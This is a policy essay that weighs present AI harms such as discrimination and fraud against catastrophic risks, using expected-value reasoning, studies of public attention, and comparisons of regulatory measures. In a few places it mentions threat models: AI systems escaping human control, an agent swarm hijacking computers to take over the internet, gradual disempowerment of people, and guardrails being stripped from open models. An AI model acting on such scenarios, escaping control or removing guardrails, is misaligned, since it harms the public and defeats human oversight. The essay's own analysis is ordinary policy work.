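Supporters of putting catastrophe first usually argue from expected value, as in the earlier comparison of fraud with a pandemic. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance that AI will kill 8 billion people, nearly everyone alive, and a programme would cut that chance by one hundredth. If $p$ is the risk, $f$ the fraction by which the programme cuts it and $N$ the number of people who would die, the programme saves

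$$pfN = 0.001 \times 0.01 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 80{,}000$$

lives in expectation. If the risk is one in a million, the same programme saves 80.

Whether 80,000 or 80 is a good result depends on what else the money could do. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that \$5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria, a figure quoted by Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. At that price, \$100 million saves 20,000 lives. If the AI programme also costs \$100 million, it does better than bed nets in some of these cases and far worse in others:

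| Risk of catastrophe | Lives saved if the programme cuts it by 1/100 | Lives saved if it cuts it by 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80,000 | 800 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 80 | 0.8 |

The programme's effect is at least as hard to know as the risk, because nobody can compare the same century with and without the programme. It could even increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that restricting AI development would probably do so. If they are right, a higher estimate of the risk weakens the case for such restrictions.

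Most present harms from AI aren't deaths, so comparing harms by lives lost leaves them out. Economists sometimes convert other losses into equivalent deaths using the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying. The US Department of Transportation used \$11.8 million in 2021, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*. At that value, the \$12.5 billion that Americans reported losing to fraud in 2024 is equivalent to about 1,060 deaths. The conversion is crude because it ignores the victims' distress and treats the money as destroyed, even though the fraudsters have it.

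### Irreversibility and neglect

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom points out that people can't learn from extinction as they do from other disasters, so they have to take the right precautions beforehand. Amsterdam, by contrast, could test its welfare model on real applicants and abandon it when it proved unfair.

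The irreversibility of a catastrophe is a good reason to act on weaker evidence than we would normally want. But it doesn't make the catastrophe more likely, and some precautions are also hard to reverse. Bostrom himself warns that surveillance strong enough to monitor the whole population could lead to a lasting tyranny, and that governments could use speculative dangers to justify aggression or restrict civil liberties. Irreversibility is therefore also a reason to prefer precautions that people can later undo.

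Some present harms are also irreversible for the person who suffers them. A better chatbot can't bring back a teenager who has killed himself, but his parents can still sue and the company can change its product, so that fewer others die.

Bostrom's argument from neglect is that the market provides too little protection from extinction because that protection benefits everyone, including those who don't pay for it. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so if it paid for the whole programme in the first example, only about 3,300 of the 80,000 lives saved would be American. Future generations would also benefit but can't pay. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) likewise expected individual countries to spend too little, and noted that small yearly risks add up. A 0.1 percent risk each year, for example, becomes about 5 percent over 50 years.

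In 2013 Bostrom also showed that academics had written very little about human extinction compared with less important subjects. That evidence is out of date for AI, now that governments test models and the largest developers employ safety researchers. The first people to work on a neglected problem can often make easy gains, but those gains usually shrink as more people join them. Each country still has the same incentive to leave the burden to others.

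### Counting future generations

The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much larger than the difference between peace and the first war, because the second war would also prevent all later history. He thought most people see the larger difference between peace and the first war.

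Bostrom estimates that if a billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, there could be at least $10^{16}$ future lives of normal length. The invented programme lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, so by this reasoning it saves 100 billion future lives. Even if the original risk was only one in a million, it saves 100 million. The choice between the programme and bed nets then no longer depends on which of the two risk estimates is right. Bostrom concludes that people acting for humanity as a whole should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

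One can resist this conclusion by denying that it is a loss when someone never exists. On that view, the programme saves only the 80,000 people we started with. Bostrom also offers reasons to care about extinction that don't depend on adding up future lives. For instance, we might owe some loyalty to projects that many generations share, such as science or the pursuit of a fairer society. These reasons don't imply that preventing extinction is worth billions of times more than saving a life today.

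Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully, but disputes the arithmetic. To reach $10^{16}$ lives, humanity would have to survive for ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the average extinction risk would have to be below about two in a million per century. Yet many people who want more work on these dangers put the risk for this century at 15 to 20 percent.

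If humanity faces the same extinction risk $r$ in every century, the expected number of further centuries is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = \frac{1-r}{r}$$

If the risk is 20 percent per century, humanity can expect only four more centuries. At a billion lives per century, that means 4 billion expected future lives instead of $10^{16}$, and the programme saves 40,000 of them in addition to the 80,000 people alive now. Thorstad concludes that the more dangerous the future is, the less we gain by removing one danger, because another will probably destroy humanity soon afterwards. People who emphasise how high the risk is may therefore be weakening their own case.

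He also doubts that the population will stay as large as the planet could support. He cites a projection by Geruso and Spears that if birth rates continue to fall as many demographers expect, at most about 30 billion more people will ever be born. In that case, the programme saves at most 300,000 future lives.

Thorstad's calculation depends on risk staying high. Some philosophers think humanity is in a "time of perils" and that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues that even a small chance of this is enough. If there is a 10 percent chance that such a safe state is possible, and a 10 percent chance that nothing else kills us before we reach it, the programme is a hundred times less valuable but still saves a billion future lives.

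This is a strong reply, because ruling out a safe future almost completely would take great confidence. But Bentham's Bulldog goes much further, appealing to futures with $10^{52}$ or even infinitely many happy minds. A commenter under the post objects that if a small chance of infinite value counts, then every action has infinite expected value, because each has some chance of leading to it, and we can't rank them. Another points out that the reply needs extra assumptions, such as a technology that removes nearly every other danger.

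So counting future generations could add nothing to the 80,000 lives or multiply the figure by more than a million. An official deciding how to spend \$100 million can't get a reliable ranking from a calculation that uncertain.

### What do we owe to present victims?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed it, including Bengio and Elon Musk. Three days later, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied in a statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute.

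DAIR (2023) objected that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. The reply said companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic media was spreading, and a few firms were gaining power. It also named groups who should have a say in decisions about AI, including immigrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies had copied, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems. An essay in Scientific American adds people whom police wrongly arrest and employees who lose wages to management software.

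The best argument for putting these people first comes from justice. A company that profits from a system owes a remedy to anyone it wrongs, and doing more good elsewhere doesn't remove that obligation. For example, a landlord whose screening software unlawfully rejects Black applicants can't excuse this by donating to pandemic research, even if the donation saves more people than the software harmed. The expected-value argument leaves out such obligations because it depends only on how much good an action does, not on who caused the harm.

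The other reasons people give are less decisive. Some present harms are certain because they have already happened, but a programme to reduce them may still fail, as Amsterdam's attempt to correct its welfare model did. The evidence for other present harms, such as AI's effect on election results, is weak.

We sympathise more easily with victims we can identify, and those victims can say what went wrong and what would help. But the victims of a future pandemic would be just as real, though nobody can identify them yet.

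Some present harms have known remedies. DAIR asks for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data, label synthetic media and take responsibility for what their products generate. Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* recommends starting from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022, and giving it enforcement power. Working on harms with known remedies wastes less money on failed experiments. But this argument is much stronger for discrimination than for the loss of entry-level jobs, for which nobody has a proven solution.

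Finally, present harms often fall on people with little power. A welfare applicant can't lobby the government the way a technology company can, so officials who only respond to pressure will give her too little protection. Bostrom makes a similar point about future generations, who can't lobby anyone. But a government can ask the welfare applicant what she wants and give her a right of appeal now.

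### Can a policy depend on a guess?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using numerical estimates of extinction risk to justify policy, partly because there is no base rate to check them against, but they don't want governments to ignore extreme risks. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the lower quartile of the AI specialists' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.25 percent, and the upper quartile was 12 percent. In the invented example, the lower figure gives 200,000 lives saved and the higher one gives 9.6 million.

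A good forecasting record doesn't show which estimate of a risk is right. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this by imagining one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold, yet under one common scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

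They also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that a government that restricts people's freedom should be able to justify doing so with reasons that don't depend on a belief reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing open-weight models, for example, would burden researchers and small companies, and telling them that some experts feel the risk is 10 percent would do little to justify it.

The usual reply is that a government can't avoid estimating the risk, because its decision already implies an estimate. Suppose the US government refuses to fund the \$100 million programme. At \$11.8 million per statistical life, the programme would be worth its cost if it saved about 8.5 Americans in expectation. With 330 million Americans and a cut of one hundredth, it would do so if the risk were above

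$$\frac{8.5}{0.01 \times 330{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{390{,}000}$$

By refusing the programme, the government acts as if the risk were below one in 390,000, or as if the programme wouldn't work. A commenter on Marcus's newsletter recommends working out such a threshold before arguing about probabilities. The official then only has to judge whether the risk is above it, which is much easier than deciding whether the risk is 0.4 or 3 percent.

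Bostrom gives another reason not to dismiss a risk that someone has calculated to be tiny: the calculation may be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the analysis is seriously flawed, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and most of it comes from the possible flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor find this reasonable, but note that no model can be used to calculate the chance that it is wrong, so the final figure is still a guess.

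The reply about implied estimates is convincing for research and other modest spending, because taxpayers lose some money if the estimate is wrong. It is weaker for bans and surveillance, which can deprive people of work or privacy, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right to demand better evidence for these measures.

### Catastrophic misuse

The debate often compares present harms only with the risk of AI systems escaping human control, which leaves out catastrophic misuse. A group could kill millions of people by using AI to make a pandemic agent, even if the model followed its instructions exactly. The group would need the intention, the materials and enough help, but none of the premises about training or unintended goals would need to be true.

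Bostrom worries about any technology that gives great destructive power to many people, because in a large population someone will probably use it. If a million people could each start a pandemic, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year would be 63 percent. Nuclear weapons haven't given many people such power because they require material that is rare and expensive to make.

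There is more evidence about biological attacks than about loss of control. Several countries ran biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, and the Aum Shinrikyo cult in Japan tried to use biological agents to kill large numbers of people. But estimates of the risk still vary enormously. Thorstad examines a study by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who asked whether it would be worth spending \$250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 percent. They estimated the risk in three ways. Thorstad then recalculated the cost of saving a year of life, assuming a 20 percent extinction risk per century from all causes and a programme that reduces the biological risk only in this century:

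| Estimate | Expected biological catastrophes per century | Original cost per year of life | Thorstad's corrected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.005 to 0.02 | up to \$5 | \$250 to \$1,000 |
| Second | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | \$31 to \$1,600 | \$60,000 to \$3.1 million |
| Third | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | \$18 to \$50 | \$35,000 to \$100,000 |

The best global health programmes save a year of life for about \$100. After the corrections, the biological programme doesn't match that cost under any of the three estimates. If the total extinction risk is 1 percent per century, it matches that cost only under the first estimate. The highest estimate of biological risk in the table is more than 12,000 times the lowest, so better evidence about the risk could change the answer.

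Shulman and Thornley avoid the dispute about future generations by counting only the benefits to Americans. They propose a ten-year programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, costing less than \$400 billion. They assume that it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. Using a low value of \$7 million per life and discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years, they get

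$$\frac{181{,}500 \times \$7\text{ million}}{1.07^{10}} \approx \$646\text{ billion}$$

About four-fifths of this benefit would go to Americans who are already alive, so the result supports spending much more on catastrophes without assuming anything about the value of future people. But the 0.1-point reduction is a judgement, and the programme would no longer be worth \$400 billion if the true reduction were below about 0.06 points. Only up to \$10 billion of the money would go to AI safety and governance, so the total mainly supports spending on biological defences.

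Their argument about ordinary pandemics doesn't depend on predicting an unprecedented event. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated \$16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad happens about once a century. Reducing the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would therefore be worth \$32 billion a year, more than the proposed pandemic measures would cost. The measures include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and early detection of new pathogens. All of these would also help against an engineered disease, whether or not its makers had used AI.

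### Positions between the two

Some people argue that neither should come first. In 2023 Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, quoted a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future dangers both "warrant urgent attention", according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. That is a reasonable starting point, but an official with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend on each.

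One option is to fund resilience, meaning protections that are useful in many possible futures. Examples include the pandemic measures and faster repair of software, which helps against today's criminals as well as future AI agents. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies like these, which do more good than harm even if the extreme risk is negligible. A reader commenting on their essay replied that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. A government that funded only resilience would never fund research on controlling systems far more capable than today's, which might be nearly useless if such systems never arrive but essential if they do.

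Another option is to spend each additional dollar where it does the most good, which isn't always on the largest problem. Suppose the first \$10 million spent on auditing welfare systems finds half of the unfair decisions, the next \$10 million finds a quarter and the next an eighth. The first \$10 million may well do more good than further research on loss of control, but the third may not. If both kinds of work have diminishing returns like this, the best budget will often include some of each.

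The answer also depends on how else the money could be used. Suppose an official thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that the catastrophe risk is 0.1 percent, and that it is otherwise negligible. The hypothetical programme would then save an expected 800 lives, at \$125,000 each. That is cheap by the standards of American transport safety, but it is 25 times what bed nets cost per life saved. The same project can therefore be worth funding from a transport budget but not from the budget of a charity that could buy bed nets instead.

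Allocating money by marginal benefit works less well when the benefits are hard to count or compare. An analyst can estimate how many lives a vaccine will save, but putting a price on a false accusation of fraud is much harder. Officials may favour the benefits that are easiest to measure.

A third approach is to guarantee present victims a minimum of protection and then spend the remaining resources on reducing extreme risks. The minimum could include human review of important automated decisions, compensation for people harmed by a system, and a ban on discrimination. This respects the argument from justice, because a large expected benefit to others wouldn't override anyone's right to a remedy.

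Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should fund measures against catastrophe only as far as a standard cost-benefit test justifies. A government that cared above all about humanity's long-term survival might cut pensions and medical care to reduce the risk of extinction very slightly, and they argue that voters would reject this. Their limit protects the present population as a whole, but it doesn't guarantee anything to a minority that an AI system treats unfairly, since the majority might not object. Guaranteeing victims a minimum of protection would require legal rights.

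A policy of putting present harms first would need a clear limit, because a promise to end all of them could use up any budget. For example, an agency can pay for a right to have a person review a benefit decision within 30 days, and a court can check that the agency honors it. If a company caused the harm, the law can make it pay for the review and the compensation.

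## Do the two concerns compete, or do the same measures serve both?

Present harms and catastrophic risks compete only if the money or attention that goes to one is lost to the other. Many critics believe that talk of extinction already distracts governments from the harm AI does now. There is little evidence that such talk distracts the public, and slightly more that it has narrowed the work of some institutions.

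### From the pause letter to "pacing"

The dispute took its present form in 2023. Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading scientists and the heads of several AI companies signed it. In June, Nature responded with an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a commentary disputing the editorial, notes that the question had by then reached the White House and Downing Street.

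Opponents of regulation make the same charge for a different reason. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and technology investor, who in 2025 called the idea of imminent human-level AI "a distraction". His camp worries that rules will hold the industry back, while Nature's editors wanted action on present risks.

The argument revived in July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,300 eventually signed. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stresses that the signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown, not begin one.

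In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI development to slow down. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By September 2026, AI was speeding up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a swarm of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. In November, he still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, but proposed legal speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

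Leaders of several rival companies backed the September essay. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down and that China's leadership dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook".

Many critics objected less to slowing down than to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but points out that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* makes a similar complaint about the July letter, which left out surveillance, war, inequality and whether the public may refuse the technology. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would give the decision to a citizens' assembly independent of companies and national governments. In October, Arc Digital's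 *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems* restated the older charge that apocalyptic talk is useful to people who oppose proven ways of regulating technology.

### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

The distraction claim is true only if attention has shifted away from present harms and talk of extinction caused the shift. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that critics often don't establish the cause. For example, investment in generative AI rose as warnings of extinction spread, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. The paper concedes that warnings could distract people if they concerned only imaginary future systems and openly played down current harms.

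Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines and their opening lines about existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits, except for a control group, which read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

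Reading about existential risk didn't consistently lower people's concern about AI's immediate harms. It made them rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. In the first study, it also made them rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. In every group in the third study, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and roughly as serious if they happened.

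In the second study, however, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third study found a rise of 0.11 points, indistinguishable from zero. A simple average of the two is a fall of about 0.16 points, so any distraction effect here is small.

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that worrying more about one AI risk makes a reader worry less about another. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, because participants read five headlines and answered straight away. Participants could also rate every risk as worrying, but a parliament with time for one AI bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about funding, expertise and regulation, and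 cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas make documented harms less visible.

### Budgets, laws and lobbying

There is some evidence from Britain that attention to catastrophic risks distracts institutions from present harms. In 2023 the government gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, while a public research programme on responsible AI received £31 million. The smaller programme might have received no more without the taskforce, so the difference doesn't show that it lost anything. But when ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. They kept fraud and child sexual abuse in its remit, so the change was more a shift from fairness to security than from present harms to future ones.

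American laws don't fit well with the claim that concern about catastrophic risks distracts from present harms. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, and signed several bills on deepfakes. A year later he signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and a law on companion chatbots two weeks apart. Colorado did postpone its law against discrimination by AI systems in 2025, but after businesses complained about the law's cost and complexity. Such lobbying seems a bigger obstacle to laws on present harms than fear of extinction.

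AI companies and their investors have also paid for both sides of the argument. The first target of Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a law on catastrophic risk. Anthropic gave \$20 million to a rival group that favours regulation. So the industry has no single plan to frighten people about the future, but its money can still influence which dangers legislators hear about.

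Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that such influence also comes from reputation, because journalists treat people who build AI as the authorities on its dangers and ignore other experts. This criticism is more persuasive than the charge that warnings are marketing. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* disputes that charge, arguing that the warnings have led politicians to call for hearings and pauses, which threaten the companies' revenue and plans to sell shares.

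### What people fear most

Poll results are mostly consistent with the experiments. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 77 percent of Americans worried that AI could cause political chaos and 71 percent that it would put too many people out of work permanently. That summer YouGov found that about 43 percent were concerned that AI might end the human race. The two polls asked different questions, and both predate the events of 2026, which may have increased concern about extinction. Still, many of the 43 percent presumably worry about their jobs as well.

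Experts are no more united. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts each chose the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent of experts), the centralisation of power (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 percent, so even the top choice was only about twice as common as chance would produce. The top three include both catastrophic misuse and social harm, which makes it hard to sort the experts into two camps.

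### When present harms add up to a catastrophe

The division between present harms and catastrophic risks may be unsound if present harms can grow into a catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). In a "decisive" catastrophe, a superintelligent system destroys humanity or ends its prospects in one sudden event. In an "accumulative" one, harms that people usually class as ethical or social build up until society can no longer cope. Society might survive manipulation, surveillance, job losses or security failures separately, but together they could weaken institutions so much that the next shock causes a collapse.

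Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this scenario every reaction makes matters worse. Real societies notice damage and repair some of it. A simple model shows how much this matters. If AI does $a$ points of damage to institutions each year, and people repair a share $r$ of the accumulated damage, the total levels off at

$$S = \frac{a}{r}$$

In an example with invented numbers, AI does 2 points of new damage a year to each of two societies. The first repairs 10 percent of its accumulated damage each year, so the total levels off at 20 points. The second repairs only 4 percent, so its total heads for 50. Nobody knows where the real breaking point is, but if it were 40 points, the first society would survive indefinitely and the second would fail after about 40 years. Kasirzadeh's argument is therefore most worrying for harms to the press, courts and elections,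 through which people repair everything else.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe a different path, with no collapse. Institutions have served people partly because they needed them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, each employer or ministry has a reason to rely on it a little more, and people lose the means to insist on their interests. This could end in a permanent loss of control even if nobody builds a hostile system.

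Jedlička objects that people would fight back. He thinks the two scenarios leave out conflict and collective action, and that fear of advanced AI could cause major upheavals before the technology arrives. Opposition to AI in 2026 suggests he is right about the early stages. It is less clear whether resistance would still work later, because a strike has little force if the employer can run the business without the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues argue persuasively that people would lose this leverage, but they have not shown that people would wait until then to resist.

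If either argument is even partly right, some social policy also reduces existential risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from lost jobs to people who can't afford basic needs, and concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing AI's spread and meeting those needs. Income support would then count as a safety measure. But many present harms, such as a false accusation of welfare fraud, won't lead to anything larger, so the case for dealing with them needs other grounds.

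### Agreeing on measures but not on reasons

Some researchers questioned the division into two camps well before the pause letter. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that it was a mistake, since work on today's systems can also affect how people handle later ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), argued that the labels mixed up four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme. Someone who studies job losses that existing models might cause decades from now would fit neither camp.

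The most practical proposal is in Stix and Maas's *Bridging the gap* (2021), which borrows the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons. The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026), written by longtime activists for social justice, shows how this might work. It calls for a moratorium on new computing capacity for training the largest models until there are enforceable standards for safety, transparency and the environment. People who fear superintelligence and people who fear higher electricity bills could both support that. But such an agreement may end as soon as one side gets what it wanted, for example if a company meets the safety standard but not the environmental one.

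### Five measures compared

| Measure | Misuse | Societal harm | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Finds weak guardrails | Helps if it continues after launch | Helps, though the tests can be dangerous |
| Incident reporting | Reveals new methods of attack | Helps if the rules cover social harms | Reveals near misses |
| Developer liability | Helps if victims can trace the harm | Helps with identifiable victims | Weak for the largest disasters |
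| Limits on open weights | Keeps hosted guardrails in place | Can concentrate power | Mixed |
| Slower development | Gives defenders time | Slows new disruption only | Gives researchers time |

Independent testing could serve all three purposes if its scope is broad enough. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) describes Amodei's proposal in June for compulsory testing, under which the government could block a model because of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that speeds up the other three. He sensibly wanted to keep the power that narrow to prevent political abuse. But a regulator with only that power could not block a model for rejecting qualified job applicants because of their race. Detecting that kind of discrimination requires a second kind of test, on real decisions after launch, like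 the one that exposed Amsterdam's welfare model.

Testing for one danger can also create another, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face, so testers need a strictly isolated environment before they measure how much damage a model could do. They also need independence from the company whose model they test. Karpf notes that supervisors work inside banks because governments require it, and doubts that evaluators paid a fifth of an engineer's salary would stay critical of a company that might hire them.

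Incident reporting has fewer drawbacks. A shared record would help companies recognise an attacker who moves between services, and might have helped OpenAI's staff understand sooner what the secret message board meant. Reporting helps with societal harm only if the rules count that harm as an incident. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, a category limited to catastrophic dangers, so a chatbot that encourages someone's dependence would normally fall outside it. The main conflict is over publication, because details that help other companies repair a weakness may also help criminals exploit it. Companies could send the full details to a regulator in confidence and publish a shorter account.

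Liability works best for harms that have a victim, a traceable cause and a company able to pay. Karpf cites Lina Khan, the former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could already do far more to hold AI companies liable. For a catastrophe the threat is much weaker, because a company can't lose more than it has. If $p$ is the chance of a disaster, $D$ the damage and $W$ the company's wealth, its expected bill is at most

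$$p \times \min(D, W)$$

A company worth \$100 billion that creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a \$1 trillion pandemic causes \$1 billion of expected damage, but its expected liability is only \$100 million because it can't pay more than it is worth. Compulsory insurance would narrow that gap, though no insurer could cover human extinction. Liability can also work against the other measures. A company that expects a lawsuit has a reason not to record its near misses, so a reporting law may need to bar those reports from being used as evidence in lawsuits. And a developer that fears being sued over one bad answer may have its chatbot end every conversation about suicide, even those that were helping.

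The two concerns conflict most over limits on open weights. These limits preserve a model's guardrails, but they also reduce outside research and competition and leave customers dependent on a few companies. This kind of concentrated power was the experts' second-greatest concern. The limits can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face needed an open model in July because closed models' guardrails blocked its analysis of the attack, according to ACS's *'Superhuman' AI agents are actively stealing your data*. Limiting only models above a tested level of danger would avoid most of these problems.

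Slower development would help most with loss of control, if researchers used the time. It would also give hospitals longer to repair their software and workers longer to retrain. It would do nothing about products already on sale, so it couldn't replace consumer protection or rules on automated decisions. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Amodei wants exemptions from competition law so that companies can coordinate a slowdown. Such exemptions could help a few leading companies protect their position. That risk would be smaller if a public regulator set the same limits for everyone.

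A slowdown by the leading companies alone could make misuse easier. If only the closed developers stopped for six months, open models could overtake theirs, and the most capable model would have guardrails that anyone could remove. Open developers might slow down too, since some train their models on closed models' answers. But a government that wanted to reduce both dangers would still have to include open developers in the agreement.
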